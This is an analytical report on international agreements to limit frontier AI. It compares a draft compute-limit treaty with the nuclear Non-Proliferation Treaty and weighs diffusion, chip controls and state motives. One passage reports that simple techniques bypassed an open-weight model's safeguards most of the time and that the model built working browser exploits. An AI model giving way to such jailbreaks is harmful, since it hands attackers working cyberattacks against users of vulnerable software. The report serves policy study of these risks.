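# Which states would accept limits on advanced AI when the capability spreads cheaply

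## What a limit on AI would ask of states, and how the nuclear treaty works

A limits agreement for artificial intelligence (AI) commits states to cap, license or supervise the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. None was in force in December 2026. Researchers have drafted several, and Finke (2026) cites four in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* before asking how such an agreement might end. Drafters borrow heavily from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which nearly every government has promised either not to acquire nuclear weapons or not to pass them on.

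A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so an agreement to limit AI most needs the states that could build frontier AI themselves, which also give up the most by signing. Even a few states staying out could undo the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of AI, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

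Falling costs make the problem worse. The spread of a capability to more actors, called diffusion, happens as it gets cheaper, as others copy it and as researchers publish it. Once a second-rank power can afford what only the leaders could before, it has more to gain by holding out and catching up while the members stand still. It also has more to gain by joining and cheating, because a small project is easier to hide than a large one.

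In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leader that pauses AI development and a follower, six months behind, that continues. The follower's monthly progress is the sum of its own research and a diffusion term, δ(F − G), where F is the leader's capability, G is the follower's, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. With δ at about 0.106, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to draw level, and copying alone never carries it past the leader.

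The second temptation grows the longer the pause lasts. Suppose both countries pause and the follower later breaks the deal in secret. Computing power keeps accumulating during the pause, so a follower that breaks out after 24 months reaches the frozen frontier in 5.74 months, compared with 12 at the outset. The other country then has about half as long to notice and respond. Gan's model takes many of its inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and includes only two players. It illustrates a mechanism but does not show what additional states would do.

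### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Its purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by other researchers, uses the draft as its model agreement and describes the treaty's two pillars as chip controls and research restrictions.

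The draft's central rule limits training, the computation that produces a model, by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, it uses. The rule bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without permission. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

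These ceilings are deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the 10²⁴ threshold by the middle of that year. The drafters wanted a margin in case algorithms improved, and they cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the great naval powers to scrap ships they already had.

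FLOP cannot be observed from outside a building, so the draft controls chips. It measures their computing power against the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Any linked or co-located set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility the government has declared. Each member has 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared sites and submit a register of the chips. The register must give their location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where they exist. The member must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners keep their chips, but inspectors monitor their use continuously, and if inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing, its owner must switch it off.

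The limit is 16 H100s because, at realistic efficiency, that many chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster just under the limit therefore could not do much forbidden training in a useful time. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably easy too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

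The draft treaty also restricts research, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If the trend continued, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which half a million dollars' worth of 2025 chips could perform within a week. A ceiling on computation alone would therefore restrain capability less and less. Members would have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training spread across scattered sites. The ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing any research that the treaty's technical body classes as prohibited. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal.

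The Executive Council begins with the United States and China as its only members. It decides by consensus, and each of the two has a veto over the technical body. Other treaty members can request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but it goes ahead only if both council members agree. They can also suggest amendments, but the council need not adopt them and can amend the treaty by its own consensus. The drafters defend this arrangement as a reflection of who leads in AI, and they leave room for more seats. A middle power that joined would have to open its data centres to inspectors answering to two larger powers, under rules those two could change without its vote.

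In return, such a state would mainly get continued use of the technology. Members may keep running existing models on monitored chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also assumes, and sales of AI chips between members carry a presumption of approval. But both council members must agree to each transfer of chipmaking equipment, because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

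By default, members refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. Outsiders may still rent computing power in member states, under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues note that members could stop this too. Joining is voluntary under this text, but members apply its prohibition on working toward superintelligence to every state. If credible evidence shows a state doing such work, members may impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. A member that withdraws can face the same measures.

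### Three strengths of limit

Not every limits agreement would go as far. The obligations fall into three strengths, and they differ in what a state hands over.

The weakest limit is *testing and incident reporting*. Governments have developers test new models for dangerous abilities, and they tell one another about serious accidents and perhaps about large systems in use. Scher and colleagues include something close to this among the early stages of a path toward their full treaty. The United States and China would exchange confidential yearly statements on the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most consequential systems, leaving out the algorithms and trained parameters. States would have to share information but not stop building anything. A leading state would reveal something about its lead, while a state with no frontier developer has little to reveal.

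*Supervision of compute*, the chips and processing used to train and run AI, is more demanding. A state that accepts it has to find out who owns the chips on its territory, register them, and let foreigners check. The state loses secrecy and some control over its own industry. The burden is heaviest where armies and intelligence services run large clusters. The draft tries to reduce it by allowing more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but acknowledges that unequal treatment could look unfair to everyone else. A supervised state can still train large models if the rules permit it.

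Under a *cap or halt*, a state forgoes capability it might have had, along with any income and military advantage that would have come with it, without knowing how large those would have been. Finke therefore expects governments to insist on a plausible way out, since their view of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than their view of most subjects. States would give up different things under the same halt. The United States would lose its lead, as the drafters admit, while a state a few years behind would lose the chance to catch up but would also see the leaders stop.

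This ranks the obligations by strength, but a given government may rank them differently by how hard they are to accept. A government with no prospect of a frontier industry loses little under a cap and may object far more to the inspectors. A government with a large classified computing programme might also find supervision harder to accept than a cap, even if it had no wish to train anything above the cap.

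### The terms of the nuclear treaty

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The official text, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) lists five states that meet this test: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member is permanently a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it later becomes able to build a nuclear weapon.

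The treaty sets different duties for the five nuclear-weapon states and its other members. Under Article I, the five may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a state without them to acquire them. Under Article II, the other members may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. Article III requires these members, but not the five, to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities.

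In exchange, Article IV recognises all members' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith toward ending the arms race and toward disarmament, but sets no deadline.

Safeguards depend a good deal on the state being inspected. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, explains in the magazine Asterisk that under a basic agreement the government declares which materials and facilities inspectors will see. In the 1990s the IAEA learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme. It responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states may decline the protocol.

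Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other members and the UN Security Council what those events are, but it judges for itself whether they justify leaving. North Korea used the clause and went on to build weapons, and Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate. Iran may also withdraw. Its parliament was debating an exit in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later a deputy announced that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited the leadership's decision, according to *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) from Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti.

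Nearly every state has nonetheless joined the treaty. It had 191 states parties in May 2026, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Nine states have nuclear weapons, and they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. The other four are North Korea and three states that never joined, India, Pakistan and Israel. The bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states is under strain. In May, the conference that reviews the treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time running. Divisions over Iran prevented agreement on the final text, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used the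 occasion to warn the nuclear powers against assuming that others will keep their promises while Article VI goes unfulfilled.

The AI draft's restrictions are more equal than the NPT's. Its ban on large training runs binds the United States and China as it binds everyone else, whereas the NPT lets five states keep what it forbids to the others. The date the AI treaty took effect would still matter, since whoever had trained a powerful model by then could go on using it. Decision-making is less equal under the AI draft than under the NPT. An amendment to the NPT needs the votes of a majority of all members, including the five, and then binds only those that ratify it. The NPT is also less strict toward outsiders, since a member may supply a non-nuclear state that never signed, provided that the material goes under safeguards.

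### Latency and hedging

A state has *nuclear latency* when it has the technology to make a bomb but has not made one. Japan is the standard example, since it can enrich uranium and separate plutonium for its power industry but has no weapon. A state is *hedging* when it deliberately keeps the option to acquire a forbidden capability quickly without acquiring it. Iran is the usual example, because it stayed in the NPT while enriching uranium to levels that the United States argues have no civilian use.

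Nuclear latency and hedging differ in intent, which inspectors cannot observe. Writers often conflate them, as Robichaud does in Asterisk when he estimates that two dozen countries keep some latency "as a hedge". The NPT leaves room for both because it prohibits the weapon itself, while Article IV protects much of the work that comes before. A government can therefore obey every rule and stop just short of assembling a bomb.

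Scher and colleagues would set the limit much earlier, at the training run and the research behind it, because a dangerous model does its harm by running and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their council could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no member could stockpile enough to advance quickly after leaving. They would keep existing chips because they are useful, and they accept that a member that broke the agreement might therefore need little time to build dangerous AI. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen that time to a decade or more. Under the draft, a member with 100,000 registered chips and a few hundred engineers employed on permitted work would have latency in AI from the day it signed.

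## The view that cheap diffusion defeats any non-proliferation regime for AI

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both suggested that AI needs an international body like the IAEA. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two specialists in military technology, reject the idea in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that the nuclear regime works because its members control a material that outsiders need, and that AI depends on no such material. If they are right, which states sign an agreement to limit AI matters little, because the others will get the capability anyway.

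### An input that outsiders cannot get

The argument depends on *excludability*, the extent to which the holders of a resource can keep others from getting it. A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and few states have either. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear non-proliferation regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", which supplies states that want energy and refuses those that want weapons. Such a cartel fails once buyers can go elsewhere. In AI they often can, because a trained model is software, technical knowledge can be copied without limit, and companies profit from distributing their products widely.

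An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University draws the same contrast. According to the essay, the physical bottleneck of enriched uranium made nuclear non-proliferation "somewhat enforceable", but enforcement still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. That bottleneck loosened when more states learned to build gas centrifuges.

Horowitz and Kahn also stress that AI is general-purpose. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so a state that accepts nuclear limits leaves most of its economy untouched. AI has uses in almost every sector, most of them commercial. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that civil and military nuclear work are easy to tell apart, which has let the United States make arrangements with nearly 50 countries that take reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. AI has no such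 clear distinction between civil and military work. But the Bulletin overstates the nuclear distinction, since Japan's civil nuclear program also gives it the capacity to build weapons.

The last difference Horowitz and Kahn describe is that one crude, old bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A state a few months behind the leaders therefore has most of what they have, and there is no natural threshold for a treaty to set. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, because it could give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. They set the concept aside as ambiguous and unproven, but Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to prevent superintelligence.

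Horowitz and Kahn want international standards for the safe use of a technology that everybody will have, and they point to the bodies that govern civil aviation and telecommunications. Of the three strengths of limit, they could accept testing and incident reporting, but they object to denying the technology to others.

### Buying time to adapt

On this view, restrictions on a technology can still delay its spread. *Supplier controls*, the export restrictions that makers of a needed input agree on or impose, give the controlling state time before competitors catch up. Horowitz and Kahn think the real policy question is how to use that time.

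In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, is concerned more with terrorists and other malicious users than with states. She proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. This is, in her view, more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the capability from everyone. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems people develop, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urged governments to reduce the harm that a given amount of diffusion would do.

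One such buffer began and ended in 2026. In the spring Anthropic withheld general access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and offered it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that within five months the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, a model with strong abilities of the same kind, for anyone to download. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the research group Epoch AI also found the model dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox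 releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

The delay helped the defenders, but five months is a short time to repair 10,000 flaws, and much shorter than governments usually need to negotiate a treaty.

### How fast capability spreads

GLM-5.3 is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. The usual measure of diffusion is how far such models lag behind closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The lag grows between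 releases, and Kimi's had been 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier.

Other measurements give longer lags, depending on the test. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general capability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that larger gap for cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), used the institute's own cyber tests on slightly older models and found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public but eight to ten where they were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All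 these figures compare released models, but the leading companies hold stronger ones that they have not released.

A lag of three to ten months is short by the standards of arms control. A government with no AI industry can download, free of charge, a model nearly as good as those the leading companies were selling earlier in the year. It may soon be able to run such a model without a data centre, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

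But these lags arose while the leaders were racing and certain companies chose to publish their weights. Moonshot and Zhipu are Chinese companies, and Amazon is American. If the United States and China agreed to stop such releases, the main channel of diffusion would narrow sharply, although nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. Followers also cannot download a model that nobody has trained.

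### What a fixed ceiling buys

Stopping training from getting cheaper is harder than stopping the release of weights, because the savings come from ideas. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, whereas Scher and colleagues had assumed threefold.

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train in December 2026. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, reaching the same capability *t* years later takes 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ operations. That number falls to 10²⁴ when 6ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years. A developer could therefore train an equally capable model within the draft treaty's ceiling by the middle of 2029. By early 2032 the training would take 10²² operations, which the draft lets anyone perform without permission.

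The same fall reduces the number of chips a developer needs. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Performing 10²⁶ in three months would take about 12,800 H100s, which cost $400 million at 2025 prices. After the hundredfold fall, the developer would need only 128, at $4 million. By Scher and colleagues' estimates of which clusters inspectors could find, the project would go from conspicuous to nearly hidden in under three years.

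A fixed ceiling on computation therefore only delays a capability. To stop capability from rising, the members would have to lower the ceiling sixfold every year, from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²² after two years. They would also have to lower the threshold for registering chips along with it.

The delay still has value, because a ceiling removes the growth that comes from spending more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If training runs grew as fast as that spending, a fourfold rise in computation and a sixfold rise in efficiency would multiply a developer's effective computation by 24 each year. Under the ceiling, it would grow sixfold each year, which is a little over half the speed on a logarithmic scale.

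Slowing the research itself has a larger effect on this calculation. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies cut the share of their compute that goes to making models more capable, from 66% to 20% in their example. If the growth rate of the logarithm of efficiency fell in proportion to that share, the yearly efficiency gain would drop from sixfold to about 1.7-fold.

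| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁴ | Years until 10²⁶ becomes 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 1.72-fold (research cut to 20% of compute) | 8.5 | 17.0 |

The last row is optimistic. Companies would drop their least promising experiments first, so progress would probably fall by less than the budget, and a holdout's researchers would carry on as before. The first row allows for progress speeding up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that this may happen as AI takes over more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

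A small secret project might not get the full sixfold gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help substantially only in large training runs and help little, or even hurt, in small ones. In an illustration with invented numbers, one technique saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If so, a yearly rate measured on the largest models would overstate what a project limited to 10²⁴ operations could achieve, and every date in the table would move later.

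The starting figure of 10²⁶ is uncertain too. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), that threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ associated with leading models. Four days later Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that some took considerably less and that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Each tenfold error in the starting figure moves the dates by about 15 months.

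In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and wondered whether unmonitored clusters were already large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more compute. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that reproducing it with the methods of late 2026 would still take 10²⁶. These figures are one outsider's guess, but they fit what Anthropic disclosed.

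Other measures also have loopholes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies pace themselves by *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks, because loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model to solve problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability. The draft treaty partly closes this gap with a separate limit on further training.

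### Chips as the missing plutonium

Defenders of a limits agreement reply that AI depends on chips, which can be withheld because, unlike software, they can't be downloaded. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. A few governments could therefore decide who gets them, much as the nuclear suppliers did with uranium. Toner, who is sceptical of non-proliferation, accepts part of this argument. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she dismissed the warning that China would supply the United Arab Emirates if the United States refused to, and agreed with the interviewer that China could not make the chips.

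Spending also supports the reply. Anthropic credits algorithms with much of its recent progress and thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, yet its compute bill grows about fourfold a year. Efficient methods make last year's capability cheaper, but they also let developers get more out of a large cluster, and whoever has the most chips still tends to reach the next capability first.

Horowitz and Kahn anticipate this reply and answer that chips are only partly excludable, and only for now. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite tight American controls, but they do not say how many chips were smuggled, and how much the smuggling matters depends on that number. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three months would require smuggling about 12,800 H100s, a large operation with many chances of discovery. But the compute needed for a given capability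 falls sixfold a year, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb. Once the same capability took 10²⁴ operations, a smuggler would need 128 H100s, and no customs service could be expected to stop every shipment of that size.

Horowitz and Kahn also expect Chinese companies to replace what they cannot buy, since export controls give them a strong commercial reason to. For models, this has largely happened. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had ever come so close to the top. The score is much weaker evidence about chips, because the developer could have used Chinese processors, bought or smuggled American ones, or needed fewer. Horowitz and Kahn say only that Chinese companies can "potentially" replicate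 the suppliers' abilities "in time".

Access to chips therefore limits the largest training runs, but the limit can be partly evaded and will matter less each year for any given capability. Controlling chips would support a treaty less effectively than controlling uranium does, but it would still help. The leading suppliers are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, so these states have more influence over holdouts now than they are likely to have in 2030.

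### Limiting the frontier and stopping its spread

The argument from diffusion conflates two possible aims of a treaty. The first is to stop anyone from building models more capable than those that exist, and the second is to keep existing capabilities from reaching more users.

The case is very strong against the second aim. Once weights are public, no inspector can find every copy. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues, in discussing terrorists who seek weapons of mass destruction, that nobody can detect a capable model's misuse or enforce its safeguards when it runs on local hardware, and that an approach based on nuclear inspection no longer suffices. Members of an agreement could not keep a promise to withhold today's models from states outside it.

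The first aim is more achievable, because few companies can yet create a new capability, and the open-weight lag measures only how fast a capability spreads once it exists. Those companies' governments could freeze the frontier for some years without the consent of most other states, provided they also controlled the chips. Falling training costs would limit how long the freeze could last. The table suggests that a second-rank power could afford to train a model at the frozen frontier after two to nine years, depending mostly on how much research had slowed. The agreement would then need that power's consent too.

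Whether a government would consent to limits depends partly on how good the free substitutes are. Horowitz and Kahn observe that states will have much less reason to stockpile controlled chips if open-weight models a few months old are enough for most business and military purposes. They treat this as a further difficulty for non-proliferation, because controlling a few companies would no longer limit the uses that matter. But it could help a treaty that caps only frontier models, because a government already satisfied with the models it can download gives up little by promising not to train a better one, unless it fears that a rival will.

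## The view that motives, not technical barriers, held back the bomb

The argument from diffusion depends on the assumption that a state able to acquire a capability will want it. Nuclear weapons are a test of that assumption, because ten states have built them and many more could have. A *technical barrier* is the money, skill, materials and time a state needs to acquire a capability. If that barrier kept other states from building the bomb, cheap AI greatly weakens the prospects for a limits agreement. If they did not want the bomb, the barrier matters less than whether they would also forgo AI.

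In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp makes the fullest case that the technical barrier to the bomb fell long ago. Kemp is a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who once advised the US State Department on non-proliferation.

### The gas centrifuge

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and raising that share is called enrichment. The enrichment plant that the United States built at Oak Ridge during the Second World War covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium in a fast-spinning tube, where the heavier isotope drifts toward the wall. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces Kemp's description of a centrifuge plant that a handful of engineers and a few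 dozen technicians could have built by the 1960s. The plant could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

This did not take a scientific breakthrough. American engineers gave up on centrifuges in 1944 because the machines kept failing. In the Soviet Union, captured Austrian scientists, including Gernot Zippe, solved the problem with three fairly simple changes to the bearings, damping and drive. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts how Zippe later demonstrated the design around Europe and the United States, and how his work at the University of Virginia seems to have been unclassified. The US government tried to make the technology secret again in 1960, but foreigners had made the main advances and could continue their work abroad.

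### What Kemp found

Summaries of Kemp's study give different totals because they count different things. The abstract refers to centrifuge development in twenty countries, while MIT News' *3 Questions* refers to 21 programmes. Both figures could be right if one country ran two programmes. Nextgov's *Expert* reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with what the paper calls "a minimum of technical and human resources". The former British diplomat Peter Jenkins says 13 of the twenty had no outside help. The 13 and the 14 need not match, because having few resources is not the same as having no foreign help.

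In a lecture at MIT in late 2025, Kemp put the average development time at about 24 months. That covers the research needed for a machine good enough to make a bomb, but not building the plant. Australia's programme, the slowest on record, took about six years. It never employed more than six people, none of whom had worked in a relevant field. Kemp compares the engineering to three or four doctoral dissertations.

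American officials had foreseen this. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) publishes once-secret estimates by Union Carbide, a government contractor, of how long different kinds of states would need to produce weapons material with centrifuges.

| Type of state, with the contractor's examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, if the state knew of American work |
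|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with help from an industrial state | Not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

The contractor became more pessimistic about would-be proliferators' chances between 1960 and 1964, even though its own team of at most 15 people had mastered centrifuges and run a linked set of them within 15 months. Its estimates also indicate that centrifuges were difficult for the poorest states at first. This is consistent with Kemp's argument that the barrier disappeared gradually during the 1970s and 1980s, because states' industries grew while the technology a bomb requires stayed the same.

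In Kemp's view, supplier controls could not have prevented this, because the basic 1960s centrifuge design needs no material that exporters can effectively withhold, and the information was already public. Inspectors would also have trouble finding a secret centrifuge plant. Wood, Glaser and Kemp calculate in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) that a typical plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a food-service business, while the older kind of plant uses 10,000. It also leaks so little gas that nobody could detect it from more than a few kilometres away. According to Kemp's lecture, American intelligence took 34 years to conclude officially that the Soviet Union had centrifuges and about 21 to discover China's.

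Kemp would still keep the controls. They make it harder for states to build high-performance centrifuges, restrict other routes to a bomb, and force governments to solve problems they might have paid foreigners to solve. They also help intelligence agencies. The United States learned of Iran's programme around 1991, some six years after it began, because it was watching people who also worked with Pakistan. It could not have detected a state that bought nothing abroad in this way.

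### Who found it easy

Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, argues nearly the opposite, that few states seeking the bomb have managed without foreign equipment, materials and technology. Wood and colleagues' history supports him more than Kemp's totals suggest. Pakistan built its plant from designs that the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied while working for the European enrichment company Urenco. Iraq's programme floundered until German engineers helped, and Iran and Libya bought parts and blueprints from Khan.

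Albright and Kemp can both be right, because they are largely describing different states. Australia, Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges by themselves, but they had capable engineers and never built a weapon. Several governments that did want a weapon, or at least the option of one, bought designs. They might still have been able to develop their own, since buying or stealing a design is quicker than researching one. Even so, the 24-month average comes from programmes that worked, so it probably understates how long a badly governed state would need.

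Kemp concedes part of this. A state must still know how to run a research programme, and he thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. The political scientist Jacques Hymans built a theory on the same point in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). In a *Foreign Affairs* article that year, he reported that all seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Programmes had slowed even though the technology had become easier. Hymans blames rulers who, with few independent institutions to restrain them, bullied their scientists, rewarded loyalty over competence and set impossible deadlines.

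The motives view needs amending because some states tried to build the bomb and failed, mostly through poor management rather than the difficulty of the physics. Newer tools may not change this much. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that 3D printing and AI, like earlier advances, neither help nor hinder nuclear proliferation on their own.

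### A student design and a failed forecast

A state with enriched uranium or plutonium still has to design a weapon. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to see how hard that was. The "Nth country" was the unknown next country to get the bomb. The laboratory gave the job to physicists with new doctorates, no weapons experience and access only to public information. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had designed a plutonium bomb that the laboratory's experts judged credible. They had chosen the harder of the two basic bomb types because the other seemed too easy to prove anything. But they built nothing and had no plutonium, and the laboratory's specialists told them how their proposed tests would have turned out.

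Forecasters at the time tended to assume that states that could build the bomb would do so. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and said a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. By the end of 1975 six states had exploded a nuclear device, and a seventh, Israel, almost certainly had weapons. Only nine states have them today. Yet Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cites an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build the bomb in a crash programme.

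The forecast failed because it assumed that states able to build the bomb would build it. That mistake does not explain why the other states held back. Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful", and American pressure and the NPT both came afterwards, so they may account for some of the restraint.

### Why able states stopped

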